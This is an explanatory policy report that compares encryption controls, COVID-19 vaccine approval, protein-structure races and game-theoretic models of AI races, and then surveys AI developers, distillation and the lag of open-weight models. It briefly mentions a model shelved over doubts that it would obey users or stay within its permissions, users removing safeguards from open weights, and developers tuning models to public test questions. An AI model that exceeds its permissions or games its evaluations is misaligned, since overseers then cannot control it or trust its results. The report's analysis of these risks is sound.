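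Companies complained that foreign competitors were taking their customers. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* reports that in 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, called for looser controls. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most commercial encryption after a single review, and let programmers post open-source code after notifying officials.

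The export rules probably kept strong encryption out of much ordinary software for most of the 1990s. The damage lasted, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old weakened keys. The controls explain less of the delay before the 1990s. Inman said that encryption spread more slowly than he had feared because "there was no demand" outside governments, even when good systems were on sale.

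### Papers, code and model weights

A researcher can explain the method for building and training an AI model in a paper, as Diffie and Hellman did with public-key cryptography. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, spread as PGP did once a developer releases them for download, because anyone can copy them and no one can recall the copies.

Merkle needed no equipment to invent his scheme, but training a leading AI model takes a large data centre, and governments can try to restrict the chips inside it. A rival who reads how a model works still has to pay to train their own, unless they can download the model's weights.

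Government review of AI papers therefore looks unpromising. Wallerstein thought that review suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, few troublesome papers and an expert agency to read them, and he doubted that other fields were similar. AI research has many thousands of authors. Companies can keep their methods secret without any law, but GCHQ's experience suggests that others will rediscover many of them within a few years. This may happen sooner in AI, where competitors know they are working on the same problems.

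Control over the release of model weights has better prospects, provided it is in place before the weights are released. Few organisations can train a leading model, so a reviewer would have perhaps dozens of decisions to make each year, rather than thousands. But a single release would make such a model available to everyone, so every developer at that level would have to comply, including those in other countries. Szilard's proposed pact to withhold fission research failed in 1939 because one laboratory refused.

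Even full compliance would bring only a delay, as with chip controls, because training an equivalent model keeps getting cheaper and many more organisations could eventually do it.

The US government has so far mostly not restricted open weights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor them but not yet restrict them. A January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the next administration dropped the rule that May.

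Hellman argued in 1977 that businesses and citizens needed strong protection, and that keeping it from them was itself a danger to national security. Inman later came to accept much of this view. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the academics could make good systems available. Supporters of open release can make a similar argument about AI, that open models let outsiders find flaws and let defenders use the same tools as attackers.

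Opponents reply that encryption mostly protects the person using it, while an AI model might help its user attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Users who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. Vermeer therefore advises caution about copying the governance of encryption for AI that is easy to obtain but could be very dangerous. The opponents' argument is strong only for models with such abilities, which many models lack. The hard cases are models whose danger is uncertain at the time of release, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, is permanent. Encryption also lacked the demand that AI already has, and it spread slowly enough for governments to adjust.

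Hellman came to distrust how he had made his decision. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of asking what was right, and that he realised this while watching a film about the scientists who built the atomic bomb. He said he would still have published most of his work, but that it "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

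## COVID-19 vaccines: a race in which regulators set the finish line

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine had far more programmes than any weapons race. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. By 19 June the World Health Organization (WHO) listed 136 candidate vaccines, according to *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development*, and by the end of that month developers were testing 17 candidates on people. *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports that at the end of December the WHO counted 60 in human trials and another 172 at earlier stages.

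A vaccine developer also has to persuade a regulator that its product is safe and works. It usually tests the vaccine in three phases, starting with fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. In phase 3, thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers compare how many in each group fall ill. BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) notes that nobody had taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in under four years. In 2020 two American companies won emergency authorisation in less than a year.

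### Six candidates and one target

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, reports that officials required each candidate they supported to have promising early data, a large trial that could begin between July and November, and a manufacturing process that could deliver more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

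Officials also wanted several platforms, or general methods of making a vaccine, in case one failed. Perna (2021), the operation's chief operating officer, told the Senate that the plan was to support two candidates on each of four platforms. The government ended up supporting six candidates on three platforms. The mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make the virus's spike protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself.

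| Developer | Platform | First phase 3 results | American emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 9 November 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 16 November 2020 | 18 December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Viral vector | 23 November 2020 | No application by late March 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | 28 January 2021 | No application by late March 2021 |
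| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 29 January 2021 | 27 February 2021 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Phase 3 not yet begun by late March 2021 | No application by late March 2021 |

Of the three platforms, only protein had already produced licensed vaccines, and its two candidates were among the slowest. A government that backed only the proven method would still have been waiting for an application at the end of March 2021. Sanofi fell behind because its first version worked poorly in older people. Outside the six, Merck dropped both its candidates in January 2021 after weak early results. CureVac, a German company that also used mRNA, reported in June 2021 that its vaccine had prevented fewer than half of cases.

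To save time, the government paid for large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, knowing it might have to throw the doses away. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines*. Companies also overlapped some trial phases and ran some animal studies alongside human trials. But all of them collected safety data from a small group before starting a large trial, so most of the extra risk was financial.

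The programmes were less independent than the variety of platforms suggests. All six candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same spike protein, so all six would have failed if that had not protected people. This shared target helps to explain why the successes came so close together. Pfizer and Moderna also began their large trials on the same day, 27 July, and both had to wait for enough participants to catch the virus.

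Pfizer reported results and received American authorisation one week before Moderna, but the lead made little difference because governments wanted far more doses than anyone could make. At the end of January 2021, the two companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses they owed the American government by the end of March. Moderna could sell everything it made despite coming second, so it had less reason to cut corners than it would have had in a race with a single prize.

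### Early approvals in Russia and China

Developers with more lenient regulators had already started vaccinating the public. Russia became the first country to approve a vaccine on 11 August 2020, when President Vladimir Putin announced the approval of Sputnik V, developed by the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow. Only 76 volunteers had taken part in its trials, and the institute had published no results, according to Scientific American's *Russia's Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety*. Meduza's *The first vaccine that wasn't* (2020) reported that several foreign rivals were already in phase 3, which Gamaleya was only just starting. The early approval may still have helped sales, since a Russian official said that 20 countries had asked for a billion doses.

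China cleared CanSino's vaccine for its armed forces in June 2020. In July it began giving essential workers three others, made by Sinopharm and Sinovac (The Japan Times, 2020). According to Medical Xpress (2020), Sinovac's clearance had probably followed good results from its first two trial phases, which would be more evidence than Russia had published. In September the United Arab Emirates became the first foreign country to follow China's example (Fortune, 2020). By November Sinopharm said it had vaccinated a million people, although it had not finished its trials (Fortune, *A Chinese vaccine maker says it's inoculated 1 million people*, 2020).

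Neither Russia nor China suffered the disaster that critics feared. Gamaleya reported in February 2021 that Sputnik V was 91.6% effective, though outside scientists questioned the data, and the WHO later listed Sinopharm's and Sinovac's vaccines for emergency use. But nobody could have known this when the injections began, because a vaccine can look good enough to enter phase 3 and then fall short, as CureVac's did.

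### Nine companies and a two-month rule

In the United States, many people feared that President Trump would force through a vaccine before the election on 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine companies promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the companies wanted to reassure the public and counter fears of political pressure. Eight of them were developing the six candidates in Warp Speed, and the ninth was Merck.

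The text, published as Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge*, contains no numbers. It refers instead to the requirements of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had said in June that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, and on 6 October it published more detailed guidance. Mezher (2020), in *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, lists the main requirements:

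- a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose
- safety data on well over 3,000 people who had received the vaccine
- at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, to help check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse

A median of two months means that at least half of the participants had been under observation for that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA officials, give two reasons for this period in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. It is also the shortest period that would give some confidence that protection lasts. The FDA normally requires six months of safety data for a full licence, and the WHO had proposed three months of data on efficacy. Some of the FDA's outside advisers thought two months too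 short, according to slides from the FDA (2020), but they broadly agreed that the standard should not be lower.

The two-month rule made it impossible to authorise a vaccine before the election. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA later took three weeks to review the company's application. Adding the two months of follow-up gives a total of 102 days. To finish by election day, half of the participants would have needed their first dose by 24 July, three days before the trial began.

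All nine companies kept the promise, which added little to what the FDA already required. The FDA had told manufacturers over the summer that it expected two months of follow-up, so a company that applied early could expect a refusal. No vaccine company could sell in the United States without the FDA's consent, whereas in 1939 a single laboratory could break Szilard's pact by publishing a paper. The standard was also easy to check, because anyone could see whether a company had followed its participants for two months.

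The companies also shared a reputation, because a harmful vaccine from one of them could have turned people against all vaccines. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez had made the same point about Russia, telling Scientific American, "If they get it wrong it could undermine the entire global enterprise." This risk helps explain the industry's support for the FDA's guidance in October, which Pharmaceutical Executive reported in *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization*.

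Waiting put lives at risk, since the epidemic had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021. But Pfizer applied on 20 November 2020, only 11 days after announcing its first results. The rule may have caused a delay of more than 11 days if it also removed the incentive to analyse the data sooner.

### Pressure on the regulator

A common gatekeeper is only useful if politicians cannot easily overrule it. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel, later investigated how the White House had treated the FDA. It interviewed Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, and obtained internal messages. In September, the FDA had sent its guidance to the White House, where Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and other officials objected to the two months of follow-up. Trump publicly called the guidance "a political move" and said he might not approve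 it.

On 6 October the FDA published the same standard in an appendix to briefing papers for its advisers, without asking permission. Meadows phoned Hahn later that day to say the guidance was now approved. The panel's majority had a political interest in this story, but Mezher had reported much the same events at the time.

The pressure resumed in December after Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine, nine days before the United States did. On the evening of 10 December Hahn told Meadows that the FDA had decided to authorise it. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines immediately. Newspapers reported that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine by the end of the day. The FDA authorised it that day. The vaccine had already met the standard, so the threat probably changed the timing by a few days at most.

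The FDA had been less firm about treatments. In March it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump was promoting, and in June it withdrew the authorisation because the drug did not work against COVID-19. In August it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients the day before the Republican convention, and Hahn had to apologise for exaggerating the benefits. Regulators often accept weaker evidence for treating the sick than for vaccinating the healthy, which explains part of the difference. But manufacturers had not promised to wait for a large trial in either case. The vaccine makers' pledge probably strengthened the FDA's position, because the White House could hardly force the FDA to authorise a vaccine whose maker refused to apply.

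### Harms too rare for a trial

Trials that met the standard could not detect very rare harms. In April 2021 American health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six recipients, out of about seven million, developed a rare and severe type of blood clot. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial. At a rate of six in seven million, the chance of seeing even one case among them was about 2%. A longer follow-up would not have helped much, because the trial was too small.

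The mRNA vaccines caused rare cases of heart inflammation, mostly in young men, and these too became clear only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The trials had shown that the vaccines worked and that serious harm was not common. To deal with rarer harms, the authorities relied on monitoring after release and on being able to stop giving a vaccine.

### An FDA for AI

Some prominent people want a similar approval process for AI. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said that companies should release models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Tech Jack Solutions. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, also called for an approval system. Hinton noted that a drug company has to do work costing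 about a billion dollars to convince the FDA. He thought AI companies should face at least that requirement, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

AI has no equivalent of the phase 3 trial. Researchers can count how many vaccinated people fall ill, but no agreed measurement shows that an AI model is safe. The AI Now Institute (2024) adds that there is no consensus on what counts as efficacy for AI either, so a regulator could not easily weigh benefits against harms. Rare disasters would be even harder to test for than rare blood clots, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

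AI also has no approving body with the FDA's powers. The American government's framework for access to models before release is voluntary, and companies largely set their own standards. When Hinton spoke, OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because its own tests raised doubts about whether the model would obey users and stay within its permissions. Companies also decide how much of their test data to publish. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's power to make companies produce information is as instructive as its control over safety. Governments could require such disclosure before anyone agrees on what test results a model needs for approval.

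The main objection to an approval system is that it would cause harmful delays. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a general-purpose model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that approval favours large companies that can afford lawyers and long waits. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues for voluntary cooperation between companies and government testers instead. The vaccines partly answer the objection about delay, because Pfizer's follow-up and review took only about a month after its first results. But the FDA could move that fast because it already knew what to measure, which a new AI regulator would first have to work out. A requirement that cost a billion dollars would also exclude most small developers.

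The Cato Institute (2026) warns that officials could use the approval process to punish companies they dislike. Political interference was a real danger in 2020 too, although the White House wanted faster approval. Publishing a numerical standard helped the FDA resist that pressure, and an AI regulator without one would be easier to pressure into either speeding up approval or withholding it.

Even a good approval system would cover less of the risk from AI than it did from vaccines. An unapproved vaccine can sit in a warehouse without harming anyone, but a developer can use an unreleased AI model for its own work, and thieves can copy it. Russia's early approval of Sputnik V also put few Americans at risk, whereas an AI model released in a country with a lenient regulator could quickly reach users everywhere, including in countries whose regulators had refused it.

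## Protein structures: measured evidence on whether racing lowers quality

One way to test whether racing makes people less careful would be to rerun a race with fewer competitors. That is impossible for the atomic bomb or a COVID-19 vaccine, but structural biology comes closer to allowing the comparison. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and two laboratories sometimes pursue the same protein without knowing it. This has happened more than a thousand times, and every result gets a score for technical quality.

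A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. To find the shape, researchers usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it, and fit a model of the atoms to the pattern the X-rays make. This can take months or years. Journals publish a structure only after its discoverers deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive keeps the deposit hidden until publication, for at most a year.

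### What the second team loses

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive's dates to find races. They counted a race whenever two teams had each deposited the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. They found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of the projects.

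In one of these races, a team in Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team in Irvine, California. But Irvine deposited its structure first, in March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June, with a paper in Science, and Leiden's followed in August, with a paper in a less prominent journal. Over the next five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

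This result was fairly typical. On average the second paper received 21% fewer citations than the first, or 44% of the pair's total, whereas classic economic models of such races assume that the winner takes everything. The second team was 20% less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals, but its chance of publishing at all fell only from 88% to 85%.

The loss grew with the delay. Teams that published a structure within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those that published eight months later lost about half. The gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal that published each paper, so most of the loss came from editors' decisions. Losing also reduced citations to the scientists' other papers over the next five years, by 34% for those with little experience and 16% for veterans.

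Teams from top universities won slightly more often than others, but adjusting for this barely changed the results. A bigger limitation is that the main sample omits teams that gave up before finishing their structures because they heard of a rival's success, so the losers' true share is probably below 44%. Some teams learned that they had lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer, often to study more proteins or explain what the protein does, and still received 28% fewer citations than the winners.

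Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen to a team in a race.

| | Biologists' estimate | Archive records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, once a paper is with a journal | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a beaten team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by a beaten team | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of losing by the share of citations lost gives an expected loss of 16% using the biologists' estimates and 0.6% using the records, so the biologists overestimated the loss by a factor of about 25. Only 9% of the people invited replied, and those most worried about rivals may have been the most likely to reply. Even so, the gap is wide, and it matters because scientists decide how much to hurry based on the competition they expect.

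### Important proteins and hurried work

A scientist who spends longer on a protein structure can improve it, but runs a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. The most important proteins attract the most competitors. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) therefore predicted that work on those proteins would be the most rushed and of the lowest quality.

They tested this on 20,434 proteins, using the first structure released for each. They estimated a protein's importance from what researchers knew in advance, such as its type, its species and how many papers had already discussed it. They measured quality by combining three scores that the archive calculates or checks itself. These scores measure how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model predicts data that its makers held back from the fitting, and how many physically unlikely angles it contains.

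Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Researchers deposited their structures two and a half months sooner after collecting X-ray data, and those structures scored nearly 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter.

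Important proteins may also be harder to solve, which could explain the lower quality of their structures. Allowing for a protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the effect by only about a tenth. A better test uses the structural-genomics consortia, publicly funded groups of laboratories that aimed to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They had less interest in being first, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

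| Difference between important and unimportant proteins | Other laboratories | Consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

If difficulty affects both groups equally, competition explains the difference between the columns, which is about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of work. Competition would then account for more than half of the fall in quality. The true share could be larger, since the consortia may also have competed a little.

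The most direct comparison gives the theory much weaker support. After allowing for size, structures that were in a recorded race scored only 0.02 standard deviations lower than the rest, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Their discoverers did deposit them about five months sooner. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the *risk* of a race and seldom know whether they are in one. They therefore looked at human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical value. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race and scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower. Taken literally, this means that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is hardly believable. Either the recorded races capture only a small part of the competition scientists feel, or human proteins score lower for other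 reasons as well.

An experiment avoids this difficulty by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some were told that another team was almost certainly working on it, and others that almost certainly nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but its score for these was only 3.4% lower. A survey of 8,237 scientists in several fields gave similar results. Answers about an imaginary project are weak evidence of behaviour, and scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

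Other researchers later solved many of the same proteins again, and their best versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap between the original structures and what the consortia would have achieved. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting almost from scratch. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure as a cost of racing, although some researchers probably had other reasons to repeat the work.

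Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented many of these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let that team work out the structure without competition. Hill and Stein think this made sense because growing the crystal is the uncertain step, where extra teams make success more likely, while the later steps mostly need time and patience. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

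Some journals now try to reduce the harm of being beaten to publication by agreeing to consider the losing team's paper anyway. Leonid Tiokhin, who has modelled the effects of competition on science, found that this protection reduces the temptation to rush. But he called it "no panacea", according to Lab Manager's *How to Foster Innovation in Science*.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A poor protein structure wastes money, but a careless team building very powerful AI could harm everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first such AI. The model uses three quantities:

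- **Capability**, c, is a team's skill at building AI.
- **Safety level**, s, is the care a team chooses to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, so extra safety costs an equal amount of progress. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity**, e, is how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. If e is 0, it does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

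Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team's choice limits how careful the leader can be.

1. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the second team expects a payoff of s(1 − e).
2. To win instead, the second team has to make up the difference in capability by taking less care. Its safety level must be just below s − Δ, and that is also the payoff it can expect.
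3. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team would overtake, because it would expect a payoff of almost 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from letting the leader win.

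Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the typical lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, n teams divide that range into n + 1 parts of equal average length, and the first team's lead over the second is one of those parts. With enmity of 1, average safety is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra programmes also shortened the lead in the earlier arithmetic, but there they did not affect how carefully anyone worked.

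Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that the danger increases when the teams know more. The table shows how the winner's average safety level varies with what the teams know, under the same assumptions.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 33% | 17% |

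In this example, all the damage comes from teams learning their own strength, and learning about rivals makes no difference on average. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the three figures are 100%, 44% and 58%, so teams that already know their own strength become safer when they also learn their rival's, because a leader that discovers it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

### Close rivals, better safety and better information

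In the first model, a narrower lead is always more dangerous, but the relationship is less simple in later models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time, partly by luck. At each stage, a state can use the technology at once or wait until it understands it better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

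A state that is very far behind has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, so it waits. A state that is fairly close behind may cut corners if it regards the other's victory as a catastrophe. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state no longer needs to cut corners to have a chance. If enmity is only moderate, the state that is behind would have waited anyway, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Higher enmity never reduces the risk.

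Stafford and colleagues also found that better safety research can increase the total danger. Suppose a state has a cautious version of a weapon with a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful version with a 15% risk, and will use the powerful one only if its risk is below 10%. If research lowers the powerful version's risk to 9%, the state switches to it, and the risk it runs rises from 2% to 9%. Further research then reduces that risk, and once it falls below 2%, everyone is better off than at the start. Bitter enemies would have used the powerful version even at 15%, so between them the same research lowers the risk from the beginning. Safety research is therefore most likely to increase the danger between rivals who are still avoiding the powerful version.

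An exchange may sometimes prevent the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager analysed a pact in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that when the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, looked more closely at what rivals know of one another. In their model, public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. On balance, races are safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. The exception is a very decisive race, in which a small advantage in performance makes victory much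 more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, which helps explain why they were more pessimistic about information.

### How far the measurements support the models

The protein studies support the models' basic assumption that people who expect competition spend less time on their work and produce somewhat worse results. The evidence that they hurry is stronger than the evidence that quality suffers, because every comparison shows hurrying but the direct comparison of recorded races shows no loss of quality. The effects are also far smaller than the collapse in safety that Armstrong and colleagues' model implies.

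One reason may be that biologists have less to lose. A beaten team gets 79% as many citations as the winner, which would correspond roughly to enmity of 0.21 in the model. A leader ahead by 0.2 could then maintain a safety level of 0.95. If enmity instead matched the 59% loss that biologists expect, the leader could maintain only 0.34. The comparison is loose because a beaten biologist earns those citations with their own paper, whereas a beaten team in the model benefits only from the rival's success. But it suggests that reassuring people about what they would lose could improve safety a lot, provided the reassurance is true.

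Most of the biologists overestimate the competition, so accurate information about their rivals would let most of them slow down. The few who do have a close rival would probably speed up, as the biologists in the experiment said they would. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the same two effects between states. Whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends on how many of the competitors are close. Biology is an unusually favourable case because only about one project in twenty is in a recorded race.

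The protein studies provide no evidence about the models' other main assumption, that a disaster would harm everyone. A biologist has little reason to fear a rival's poor structure, and may even gain by publishing a better one. A state or company that expects a careless rival to cause a disaster has a reason to let a more careful competitor win. But if it trusts only itself to use the technology safely, it also has a reason to rush. Structural biologists have no motive like this second one, so the studies could understate the effect of competition in more dangerous races.

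Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the race, whom the models mostly leave out. Suppose that skipping a test raises a developer's chance of winning a $10 billion prize by five percentage points and the chance of a $100 billion accident by one point. On average, skipping the test gains the developer $0.5 billion and costs the world $1 billion. A developer that had to pay for the whole accident would run the test, but one that expected to pay for a tenth would not. The vaccine makers who pledged to wait for full trials had a regulator that could refuse a product that hadn't been tested enough.

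Errors in protein structures are expensive but mostly reversible. Later teams could recover most of the lost quality within a few years because the first team's mistakes did not stop anyone from trying again. A sufficiently bad AI accident might prevent a second attempt, and the losses from haste would then include everything that attempt could have saved.

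## AI developers since 2022 as a case of parallel development

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many other companies have since built AI models with similar abilities. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon. The main Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Alibaba, ByteDance and MiniMax. These twelve programmes compete for customers, but they share far more information than the wartime bomb programmes did after censorship cut those programmes off from one another.

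### Chips, staff and copied answers

All twelve depend on very few chip suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. An interruption at TSMC would delay almost every programme, though some have much larger chip stocks than others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

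Methods spread through publications and staff. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition for staff can spread safety practices too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in those practices once a few recruits had done so. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible where a few hundred sought-after people can choose between employers.

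The most disputed link is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had done this with one of its models, but published no evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic has since said that Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts and systematically collect the answers. It also cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's developers depend on.

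Moonshot denies that its results came from distillation. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the company attributed the abilities of its Kimi K3 model to original changes in the model's architecture, and it released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after American developers had tightened their defences against distillation. The release is good evidence that Chinese developers can make progress without distillation. It is weaker evidence that distillation never helped, because a company could have collected answers from American models before the defences were tightened. The facts better support the more modest claim that distillation helps a company catch up but cannot put it ahead.

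The programmes have so much in common that they resemble the earlier example of five programmes facing a common hurdle. A method that works for one company will probably soon work for others. The links between the companies also make it harder to predict what would happen if the leader stopped. Followers that learn from the leader's answers would lose a source and might slow down. But competitors would speed up if they hired the leader's engineers or bought the chips its suppliers could no longer sell to it.

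### How far apart the developers are

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, and many Americans concluded that China had caught up. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that R1 matched only OpenAI's second-best model, since OpenAI had announced a stronger one, o3, a few weeks earlier.

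Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days between its release and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score on a combined index of tests. By this measure, R1's lag was 130 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

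A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so the result depends on when it is measured. A developer that released a model every four months and was 64 days behind at each release would be about 124 days behind on average.

The lag in open weights is also longer than the lag between the companies. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Measured to that date, Moonshot was only 52 days behind Anthropic.

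Other tests show longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity but scored only as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

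| Estimate | Kind of test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

Part of the variation comes from the tests themselves. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen, in which case public tests understate the lag.

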